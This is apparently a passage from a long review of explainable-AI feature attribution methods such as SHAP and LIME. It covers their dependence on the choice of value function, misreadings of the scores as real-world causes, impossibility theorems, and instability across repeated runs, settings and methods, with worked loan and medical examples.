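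A different weakness of conditional draws is that the scores depend on which features are listed. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two features, A and B, are both 1, where A and B are independent and each is 1 half of the time. For the input (1, 1), each feature scores 0.375. If we add a feature C that always equals B, the formula in Kumar and colleagues' paper raises A's score to 0.417 and gives B and C 0.167 each. A now looks two and a half times as important as B, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed and A is independent of C. If B is a protected characteristic and C its perfect stand-in, an auditor who lists C will publish different scores for the same model than one who leaves it out.

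Chen and his co-authors, who include Lundberg and Lee, try to dissolve the dispute. In their view the right rule depends on whether the user wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They give one example of each:

- **Loans.** The team trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws.
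- **Genes.** They took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to the correlated genes that the model had dropped.

The loan result was almost guaranteed. In a logistic regression, a feature's score under independent draws equals the change in log odds (the scale on which the model adds up its features) from replacing the feature with its average, so the test checked the method against its own formula. The gene result is more informative, but it did not require the conditional rule. With an elastic net, a model that itself shares weight among correlated genes, independent draws did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while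 the conditional calculation took six hours.

Chen and colleagues conclude that independent draws suit most uses of explanation, where the aim is to explain the model itself. That seems right for a rejected applicant who wants to know how the bank's formula treated her. Independent draws can still produce impossible inputs, though, so Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding models around independent features, for which the two rules agree. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy".

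Readers of applied research often can't tell which rule produced the SHAP values in a paper. According to Janzing and colleagues, SHAP's program for decision trees has switched from conditional averages to independent draws. The SHAP values that two papers report for similar tree models may therefore measure different things.

### From the model to the world

Both rules produce scores for a model's output, but many researchers misread those scores as showing real-world causes, such as what makes customers leave or patients recover.

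Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured how common this is in business research. They searched Web of Science, the journals of the research society INFORMS and the preprint server SSRN, and found over 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that matched their keywords. They checked each one and kept 150 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. SHAP appeared in 91% of these and LIME in 14%, with some using both.

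The team first checked each paper for signs that its authors understood the scores as descriptions of a model. If they found none, they recorded any sentences that suggested otherwise. They judged that 63 of the 150 papers (42%) clearly used the scores to draw conclusions about the data, and that another 15% were ambiguous. These figures depend on how the team read other people's wording, and the papers were not a random sample, so the true share could be somewhat different, though it is unlikely to be small.

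Prestigious journals did no better, publishing 76% of the 63 papers and 73% of the whole sample. Typical claims were that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that a certain few matter most. One paper told hotel managers what drives their guests' satisfaction. Another recommended a machine-learning model combined with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

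Ragodos and colleagues then tested such claims on simulated loan decisions. They wrote the approval formula, generated 5,000 applicants and trained a neural network that was 86% accurate. For 100 applicants, they compared the SHAP and LIME scores with the true effects in the formula. SHAP was no better than random numbers at identifying the direction of the effects or their order of importance, and LIME did better on both.

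Much of this apparent failure comes from comparing two different quantities. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If a high credit score helps applicants, someone with a below-average credit score will correctly get a negative SHAP value for it. A researcher who concludes from this that higher credit scores reduce the chance of approval has misread the SHAP value. If applicants' values are spread evenly around the average, even perfect SHAP values will have the opposite sign from the feature's weight half the time. When Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the applicant's difference from the average, the mean correlation between the estimated and true rankings rose from near 0 to about 0.6.

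The remaining errors are harder to fix. In the simulation, being married helps an applicant directly and also makes a cosigner more likely, which helps too. Yet SHAP gave marriage a negative score for one married applicant. The sign flip can't explain this, because a married person is above average on that feature. The network had probably found a way to predict approvals that didn't match the formula. Networks can reach the same accuracy in many ways, especially when features are correlated. Even when a network's predictions were almost perfect, neither SHAP nor LIME gave fully correct directions or rankings.

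Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations would not close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the world. Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the world works, so a model and its explanation can pass both tests and still give a false picture of causes.

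In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on images held back from training. Saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The maps were faithful to the networks, because swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as diseased tissue, so it took knowledge of radiology to see that the markers were irrelevant.

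Testing at new hospitals exposed that mistake, but it might not expose every such mistake. If sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital a researcher can reach, a model that detects posture will make the same predictions as one that detects disease, and further testing on ordinary patients won't distinguish them. A sick patient in a healthy person's posture would distinguish them, but the researcher has to know to look for one or to create one by editing an image.

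Oh and Jin's last case is a model that predicts perfectly on every possible input. Even this model may reach its answers differently from nature, because many mechanisms can produce the same outputs. This problem especially affects Kernel SHAP, which uses only a model's outputs and so can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always agree. If a researcher built causal knowledge into the model from the start, a faithful explanation would reflect real causes, but only because the researcher had put them there.

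*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a more favourable view. It argues that scientists can learn from simplified explanations if they validate the explanations and know where these depart from the truth, just as they learn from idealised models that are strictly false. This conflicts with Oh and Jin less than the titles suggest, because Oh and Jin also accept that an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work if outside evidence supports the suggestion. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores to propose hypotheses. For example, a hotel chain whose model gives breakfast a high score has a reason to improve breakfast in some of its hotels and compare guests' ratings there with those in the others.

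## Can a model's behaviour be inferred from its feature attributions?

People who read an attribution often want to know what the model would do with a different input. A loan applicant may wonder whether a higher income would lower her predicted risk, and an auditor may wonder whether a different postcode would change the prediction. Early evidence suggested that attributions could answer such questions. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product reviews, it recovered over 90% of the words that small regressions and decision trees relied on.

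LIME did well partly because it removes several words at once. A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did badly on the decision trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The test was lenient in counting a word as recovered if it appeared anywhere in LIME's list of ten, whatever the sign or size of its score.

Ribeiro and his co-authors also tested LIME on models that people can't interpret directly, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. They labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and asked, for each review, whether deleting those words would change the model's prediction. Answers calculated from LIME's formula were more accurate than those from three rival methods, for every model and both sets of reviews. But LIME fits its formula to copies of the review with words deleted, which is the same kind of change the test used. Its scores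 might not predict the effect of other kinds of change.

The recall test is even weaker evidence about complex models. A logistic regression adds up the separate effects of its words before converting the total into a probability, and most attribution methods can recover a sum. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the mathematical guarantees have the same limit. LIME provably recovers the weights of a linear function, and SHAP recovers the parts of a model that adds up one function per feature, but people most need explanations for models that have neither form.

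### Guessing from the scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models some of the most popular methods can leave a user no better off than guessing. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline data. This is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
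- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone.

SHAP with independent draws has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input. SHAP with conditional draws can violate linearity, because it can assign a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. LIME's scores need not add up to any particular total, so the theorem does not cover it.

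The theorem treats the user's problem as a statistical test. The user picks a feature and a window around its current value, and has two hypotheses about what the model does inside the window, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. She sees only the scores and must choose. Specificity is her chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is her chance of being right when the second is true. Bilodeau and his co-authors compute each for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, and someone who always chooses the second hypothesis gets 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that no rule for reading the scores can beat it:

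specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously and have at least one baseline value outside the window, which a single training example can supply. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the window with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition if they are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

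A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that a model predicts default risk from income alone. The applicant earns $50,000, half of the baseline applicants earn $30,000, and the other half earn $80,000. She wants to know how her risk would change between $45,000 and $55,000. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score: it is her predicted risk minus the average for the baseline applicants. Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the points:

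| Model | Risk at $45,000 | Risk at $50,000 | Risk at $55,000 | Risk at $30,000 and at $80,000 | SHAP score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | +10 |
| Q | 25% | 30% | 35% | 20% | +10 |
| R | 35% | 30% | 25% | 40% | −10 |

A small pay rise would lower her predicted risk in model P and raise it in model Q, yet income has a score of +10 in both. Models P and R predict the same risk for her across the whole window, yet their income scores have opposite signs. Adding more features does not solve this problem. If a model's output does not depend on them, linearity gives them scores of 0 and leaves the income score unchanged.

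Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version, in which any behaviour inside the window is compatible with any score. A rule that uses only the scores must treat P and Q alike, so any gain in accuracy on one is an equal loss on the other. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem showed earlier that an explanation must fail on some set of inputs. Here, it fails on inputs close to the one the user asked about.

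The model's slope at exactly $50,000 would distinguish P from Q. Bilodeau and his colleagues prove that the slope perfectly identifies whether a model reacts to a feature if the window is small enough, whereas complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing. However, the slope can mislead about the effect of a larger change.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often trained models resemble P and Q. Users who know more about the model may also be able to infer more from its attributions. If the applicant knew that the bank used a weighted sum, she could work out the weight of income from income's attribution score, her income and the baseline average.

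To get closer to typical cases, the paper considers the formula f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is a random number from a standard bell curve. It compares the signs of the score and the slope at x = 1. Take n = 2 and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The score is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. The paper puts the error rate between 25% and 50% in general. However, this result needs a condition on the baseline's average that the paper doesn't state. With a baseline fixed at 0.87, for example, the signs would differ only about 1% of the time.

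### Trained networks on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem arises with real networks, using eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. The team trained ten neural networks on each dataset from different random starts. Average accuracy on the seven classification datasets ranged from 80% to 100%.

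For 20 test inputs per dataset, the team moved one feature at a time through 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. The team used these outputs to find the true answers to two questions. The first, which matters to a rejected applicant, was whether the output was higher on average after the feature increased than after it decreased. The second was whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparable trials. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, would ask something similar.

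The team then tried to answer both questions from the scores alone. A score above some threshold counted as "the output rises", and a large score of either sign counted as "the model is sensitive". They repeated this for 40 thresholds and plotted the share of correct alarms against the share of false ones. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every plot. Simple gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the images. The paper reports these results as curves, without a summary number for each method.

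Part of SHAP's failure probably comes from how the scores were interpreted in the experiment, since the sign of a SHAP value also depends on whether the input is above or below average on the feature. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline was each feature's average than when it was each feature's minimum, which no value can fall below. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the scores for a given input and baseline.

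LIME's better results came from a version that fitted its formula to 100 copies with small random shifts in the feature values. That suits questions about small changes, but for text and images Ribeiro and colleagues used copies with features switched on and off.

### Asking the model directly

The experiment needed 20 runs of the model to find the true answer for one feature. With the team's settings for the tables, Kernel SHAP could use up to 50,000 runs per explanation (500 groups of features, each with 100 baseline records). An applicant who wants to know whether a raise would help could ask the bank to run the model with higher incomes.

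Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct check and prove a guarantee for one version of it. The user wants to know whether the model reacts to a feature within a window of width δ, and only changes in output of at least ε matter. She queries the model at n random points in the window and concludes that it reacts if the output moves at any of them. If the model ignores the feature, she never raises a false alarm. If the model reacts, the paper gives her chance of noticing as

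1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The limit matters because without it the model could react in a spike so narrow that random queries would miss it. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries catch a reaction about 92% of the time.

The number of queries needed rises quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates that a success rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. This is consistent with a success rate per query of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The user also has to know or assume a value for L, and she needs access to the model, which a rejected applicant rarely has. Still, with the direct check she has to state her question before she starts, and any error is in the answer to that question.

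### A decisive feature that scores zero

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, but many are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. A trial either applies a rule or drops it, so the theorem does not strictly cover this case, but the inference can fail for on/off features too.

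Marques-Silva and Huang have built a series of small models to demonstrate this. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through one with two features. In loan terms, suppose that a credit score depends on whether the applicant has a guarantor and whether she owns a home:

| Guarantor | Home | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
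| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

The applicant has both, so her output is 1. She could sell her home without changing the output, because anyone with a guarantor gets 1. If she lost her guarantor, the output would change to 1.5. A user who wants to know which feature her output depends on would expect the guarantor to get all the credit.

To find the SHAP values, take the four kinds of applicant to be equally common. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only the guarantor is known, 1.25 when only the home is known and 1 when both are known. The scores are:

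- Guarantor: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0
- Home: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

Learning about the guarantor raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so the guarantor's Shapley value is zero. More samples would not change this, because the value is exact. Switching between independent and conditional draws would not change it either, because the two features are unrelated and both kinds of draw give the same averages.

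Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give a family of such models in *The Explanation Game*. If the outputs without a guarantor are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, the guarantor scores 0 and the home, which is irrelevant, scores α, which can be arbitrarily large. They also answer the objection that these models have only a few possible outputs. In one of their examples, both features range from −0.5 to 1.5, and the model returns the first feature whenever it is at least 0.5. At the input (1, 1), changing the second feature leaves the output at 1, but if inputs are uniformly distributed, the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

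SHAP compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and homeowners as a group get higher outputs than other people. Interpreted as that comparison, the zeros and the 0.25 describe the model accurately. The scores mislead anyone who takes a 0 to mean that a feature doesn't matter to this applicant, as Liu and colleagues did with their eligibility rules. The examples don't show how often this happens in practice, because Marques-Silva and his co-authors chose the outputs to make the effects cancel exactly.

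### Changing the value function

Marques-Silva and colleagues blame these results on SHAP's value function, not on the Shapley value itself. The function averages the model's outputs over inputs that may have little to do with the prediction. For example, when an applicant has a guarantor, the outputs for people without one determine how SHAP divides the attribution among the applicant's features.

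Their replacement asks whether the known features are enough to guarantee the prediction. The value v(S) is 1 if every possible input that matches the applicant on the features in S gets the same output as she does, and 0 otherwise. For models with numerical outputs, the user can choose how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In the loan example, knowing about the guarantor guarantees the output and knowing about the home does not, so:

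- Guarantor: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1
- Home: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter matters to the extent that they can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. A feature that never helps guarantee the prediction always scores 0.

The new scores are never negative, so they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They record whether a change counts, but not its size. They still don't distinguish the three spam filters, because each word scores 0.5 in all of them.

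Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, find the all-or-nothing rule too coarse because it treats all sets of features that fail to guarantee a prediction alike, even when one set rules out many more of the inputs that would change it. In their example, a classifier has three features, and changing any one of them alone never alters the output. Changing features 1 and 2 together can alter it in one way, changing 1 and 3 in four ways, and changing 2 and 3 in two ways. Any two features are enough to guarantee the output, so the all-or-nothing rule gives each feature a third of the credit. The finer version, based on the Shapley value, counts the output-changing inputs that each feature rules out and divides the credit in the ratio 5 : 3 : 6.

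Calculating either version exactly takes a lot of computation. To confirm that some features guarantee a prediction, a program must account for every input that shares them, which requires a logical description of the model's inner workings. Marques-Silva and colleagues call this a challenge for highly complex models, and estimating the scores requires a very large number of such checks. For decision trees, the finer version takes polynomial time, so the running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the tree. For other models, the number of minimal sets of changes the program must list can grow exponentially.

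A model-agnostic version needs only a sample of inputs and the model's outputs for them. It treats a set of features as sufficient if no input in the sample matches the input being explained on those features but has a different output. With m features and n sampled inputs, each check takes time proportional to at most m × n. The guarantee covers only the sample, so an input outside it may break the rule.

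Marques-Silva and colleagues built a program called nuSHAP on this principle and compared it with SHAP on eleven datasets, giving both programs the same sampled inputs. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 281, but nuSHAP was slower on several small tables. They compared the programs' feature rankings with a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists and gives the top few features the most weight. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small table of iris measurements, 0.37 on census data about adults' incomes and 0.00 on the digits.

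They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of these tests. That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because the two programs measure different things and the comparison is valid only if the new scores are right. The result for the digits is especially hard to interpret, because nuSHAP had about 2,900 altered images to represent all possible settings of 784 pixels. A few pixels may look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

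### When does an explanation narrow down the model?

Marques-Silva and colleagues ask whether a score credits the right feature, while Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation tells its reader anything new about the model. If a bank explained a predicted risk of 70% by repeating that the risk is 70%, the explanation would be true of the model and perfectly stable, but useless to a reader who already knew the prediction.

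Their definition starts with the class of models consistent with what the reader already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. Once she sees the prediction for one input, she can rule out the models that disagree with it. Once she sees the explanation, she can also rule out those that would produce a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves a less complex class of models, which takes more than ruling out a few odd ones.

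Günther and his co-authors measure complexity by how well a class of functions F can fit pure noise, which learning theorists call Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1, and E is the average over both. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the class may contain no best function.) A class that can match any labels has high complexity. If the reader knows that the model is a straight line, the prediction narrows the possible models to the lines through one point, and the slope then narrows them to one line. A class containing only one line can't adapt to random labels, so its complexity is 0, which means the slope was informative.

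SHAP values with independent draws are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. They depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can place any finite set of other applicants in leaves so small that they contain none of those inputs and barely affect the average. The reader therefore learns nothing from the scores about how the model treats those people. With ten features, the reader sees only ten scores, while the Shapley formula combines averages for about a thousand groups of features.

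This also happens with models that sum one deep tree per feature, although SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution in them. In another of the paper's examples, two features are always equal in the data, and the model can take any value on each cell of a grid as long as its average over the data is 0. The scores depend on cells that no real case occupies, so a reader can't infer anything from them about the model's outputs for real cases.

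The slope at a point also can't be used to infer the model's behaviour if the model can be any differentiable function, because someone could change that slope by bending the function slightly around the point and leaving it unchanged everywhere else. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation to the slope, but their proofs concern the exact slope. LIME often covers a wider region, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to it.

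Explanations become informative if the reader knows enough about the model or if they cover more than one point:

| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with independent draws | Trees of unlimited depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Slope | All differentiable functions | The slope has a known limit and changes slowly |
| Anchors' if-then rule | Trees of unlimited depth, if the rule has exceptions | The rule has no exceptions, or the tree's depth has a known limit |

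A developer can also attach a guarantee to the explanation. If the model's slopes have a known limit, a slope is informative when reported with a region in which it changes only slowly. Similarly, a rule without exceptions is informative about trees of any depth because it fixes the model's classification throughout a region. The value function of Marques-Silva and colleagues relies on the same kind of guarantee.

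The title of the paper by Günther and colleagues suggests that useful explanations exist only for simple models, but "simple" is a broad category here. Trees qualify under any fixed depth limit, even 1,000 levels, as long as the complexity measure uses enough random inputs. An explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity even minutely, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured how much information an explanation carries. The negative results are firmer, because they assume the favourable case of exact explanations and an honest developer. They also depend on what the reader knows. A bank's own engineers know the depth limit of their trees, but an outsider who can only query the model cannot establish one with any finite number of queries.

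## Do repeated runs and different methods give the same explanation?

SHAP can give different reasons for the same loan refusal when it is run twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on one refused applicant from a German credit dataset, without changing the model. The top three features were loan size, loan duration and existing credit lines in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

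Only the random draw differed between these two runs. Explanations can also change for three other reasons, which more samples do much less to cure:

| What changes | Example | Do more samples help? |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw | The bank runs LIME twice on one application | Yes, unless two features are almost tied |
| The input, slightly | Two applicants differ by $200 in income | Only with the part that comes from the random draw |
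| A setting | The bank widens LIME's neighbourhood | No |
| The method | The bank switches from LIME to Kernel SHAP | No |

### The same method, run twice

LIME fits its formula to randomly altered copies of the input, so each run uses different data. The cap on the number of features makes small differences between runs look large. LIME chooses features with Lasso, which adds them one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with what the formula has not yet explained. If two features are almost equally correlated, a new set of copies can reverse their order, and the one now ranked lower may be left out of the explanation.

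Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, show that repeated runs can disagree even in very favourable conditions. They took the model x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent features and no noise, and ran Lasso repeatedly, each time on 1,000 new random points. In about 20% of runs, Lasso picked x₃ before x₂, which has the larger coefficient.

They then tested LIME on a random forest of 500 trees that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They explained one randomly chosen case 100 times. Each run used 1,000 copies and listed five features. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and the order of those three changed between lists.

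The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists of features by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either. Across 20 runs on a single case, the index averaged 0.61 for the leading feature alone, meaning that 61% of pairs of runs had the same leading feature. One feature leading in 15 runs and another in 5 would give that result. For the full list of five features, the average was 0.59.

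This case was less stable than average. Over 50 tumours, the index averaged 0.90 for the leading feature and 0.80 for all five. LIME was much less stable on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from. The averages there were 0.54 and 0.34.

Newer measurements suggest that LIME varies less between runs when it uses more copies and no feature selection. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, using 5,000 copies and scoring all 12 features. The median rank correlation between two LIME runs was 0.944, where 1 means identical order, and the top three features were usually the same. For Kernel SHAP, the median correlation was 0.997.

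Hwang and colleagues found much more variation in Kernel SHAP, probably because they changed the background records between runs. Kernel SHAP can randomly draw both the groups of features to test and the background records that fill in the missing features. Patel attributes the variation between runs to the groups. Hwang and colleagues drew a new set of 100 background records for each of five runs. One of their datasets, on 45,000 borrowers, has only ten features, so the program could test all 1,024 groups, and the background records were the only source of randomness.

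For a neural network trained on those borrowers, two runs gave different top features 42.9% of the time. On the German credit data and a small diabetes dataset, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs, so the refused applicant with two entirely different lists was an unusual case. On the borrower data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones.

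The scores barely changed between runs. When several features have small, similar scores, a tiny change can reorder them. A reader who sees the scores may rightly treat these features as tied, but many explanations show only a ranked list, which makes the change look more important than it is.

### Measuring stability

A bank can check LIME's repeatability by running it several times on the same application. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures for this, each running from 0 to 100:

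- **Variables Stability Index.** For each pair of runs, take the share of selected features that appear in both, then average over all pairs. Two lists of seven features with five in common score 71.
- **Coefficients Stability Index.** For each feature, calculate a 95% confidence interval for its score in every run that selected it. Find the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, then average over the features.

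Feature selection and scores have separate stability indices because runs can select the same features but score them differently, or select different features but agree on the scores of those they share. Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a loan repayment model trained on data from Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times for one reliable borrower, and the indices distinguished a good choice of settings from a bad one. Calculating the indices took about 11 seconds on a laptop.

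The second index is lenient because it counts any overlap as agreement. Scores of 0.1 in one run and 0.5 in another would count as agreement if each had a margin of error of 0.25. A high index can therefore mean either that the scores are close or that each run estimated them imprecisely.

### Two nearly identical applicants

In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. According to Patel's summary, they proposed ways to measure this and found that common methods did poorly. A simple measure of this kind divides the change in the explanation's scores by the change in the input, so a large value means that two similar applicants got very different explanations.

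But a large value doesn't always mean the explanation is faulty. Suppose a decision tree predicts a default risk of 40% for incomes below $50,000 and 20% above. The model treats applicants who earn $49,900 and $50,100 differently, so a method that gave them the same explanation would be wrong, despite being stable.

LIME can also add jumps that are not in the model. By default, its version for tabular data divides each continuous feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data, and records whether each altered copy falls in the same range as the original. LIME therefore encodes two applicants on either side of a boundary differently, even if the model makes no distinction between them.

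To test small changes in age, Patel's main experiment replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, left the model unchanged and tracked the prediction. For Kernel SHAP, this is mathematically the same as explaining the original model for a slightly older or younger person, using background data whose ages have been shifted in the same way.

Sorting ages into three equally wide bands moved them by 6.4 years on average. The predicted class changed for 5.8% of people, but the SHAP score for age changed by more than run-to-run noise for almost everyone, with a median change of about 2 percentage points of predicted probability. With ten bands that each held a tenth of the data, the median change was 0.09 points, too small to matter. For 45% of the 120 people, the predicted class stayed the same but the change still counted as large under Patel's test, because repeated runs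 of Kernel SHAP differed by even less.

The ranking of features barely changed in any version, whereas in Hwang and colleagues' tests the ranking changed but the scores did not. A single stability figure can therefore leave out the kind of change a particular reader cares about.

In four of the six versions, the change in LIME's age score was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs. Someone who ran LIME once with exact ages and once with banded ages could easily have mistaken noise for an effect of the banding.

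### How wide is LIME's neighbourhood?

For tabular data, LIME spreads the altered copies of an input over the whole range of the data and keeps the explanation local by giving nearby copies more weight. Changing the width σ of this weighting can change the sign of a feature's score.

Suppose that a bank's model predicts these default risks for a 40-year-old applicant if only her age is changed:

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
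|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 20% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 40% |

Near her own age, risk falls as age rises. Over the whole range it rises. Fitting a straight line to these five points with the weights exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from 40 in years, gives the following slopes:

| Width σ | Change in risk per ten years of age |
|---|---|
| 5 years | −4.0 points |
| 10 years | −2.5 points |
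| 20 years | +1.9 points |
| Unlimited (equal weights) | +3.2 points |

The five points are the same every time, so the differences between the slopes aren't sampling noise. A bank that picked a width of 20 years would get +1.9 every time it ran LIME. Each slope correctly summarises the model over some range of ages, but an explanation that lists only scores leaves out that range, which the applicant needs to know.

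When the width is very narrow, few copies carry much weight, so the slope depends on a handful of random points. The ridge penalty in LIME's final fit also pulls scores towards zero more strongly when the copies have little total weight. The unstable explanations in Visani and colleagues' credit example came from a bad choice of width and ridge penalty. Some of the same researchers developed OptiLIME, which looks for a width that balances stability against closeness to the model.

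Choosing a width is even harder when a model has many features, because the distances from the original to the copies become nearly equal and no width can separate near copies from far ones. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, almost all the scores were small and similar. They advise reducing the number of features before training the model, which leaves users less free to choose whichever model predicts best and then explain it.

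### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

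The team turned these answers into six measures, on all of which higher values mean more agreement:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- **Rank agreement:** the share that are in both lists at the same position.
- **Sign agreement:** the share that are in both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement:** the share that match in both position and sign.
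- **Rank correlation:** how similar the two orderings are over a chosen set of features.
- **Pairwise rank agreement:** the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

Rank agreement is strict. If one method ranks income, age and debt in that order and another ranks age, debt and income, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use a model's gradients (how steeply its output changes with each feature). The results depended heavily on the kind of data:

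| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Criminal records, 7 features | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases |
| German credit, 20 features | Generally more disagreement than on the criminal records |
| News sentences, scored by word | Rank agreement mostly below 0.1 for the top 11 words |
| Photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, scored by patch | Rank correlation of 0.90 and feature agreement of 0.95 |
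| Photographs, gradient methods, scored by pixel | Rank correlation as low as 0.001 |

The two results for photographs are not directly comparable, because a photograph has few patches but many pixels. The high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs is also weak evidence of how well they agree on other kinds of data, since on the news sentences Kernel SHAP agreed with other methods less than LIME did.

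Sampling noise can't explain most of the disagreement, because the team increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, or used far more samples than is usually recommended. For the criminal records, Kernel SHAP tested all 128 groups of features, so it didn't need to sample them.

The methods disagree largely because they calculate different things. LIME and SHAP gave the words different scores in two of the three spam filters, although both calculations were correct. A gradient and a SHAP value can also have opposite signs and both be correct. Disagreement is therefore a reason to check what each method calculates. Even when two methods agree, that is only weak evidence that either explanation is faithful to the model.

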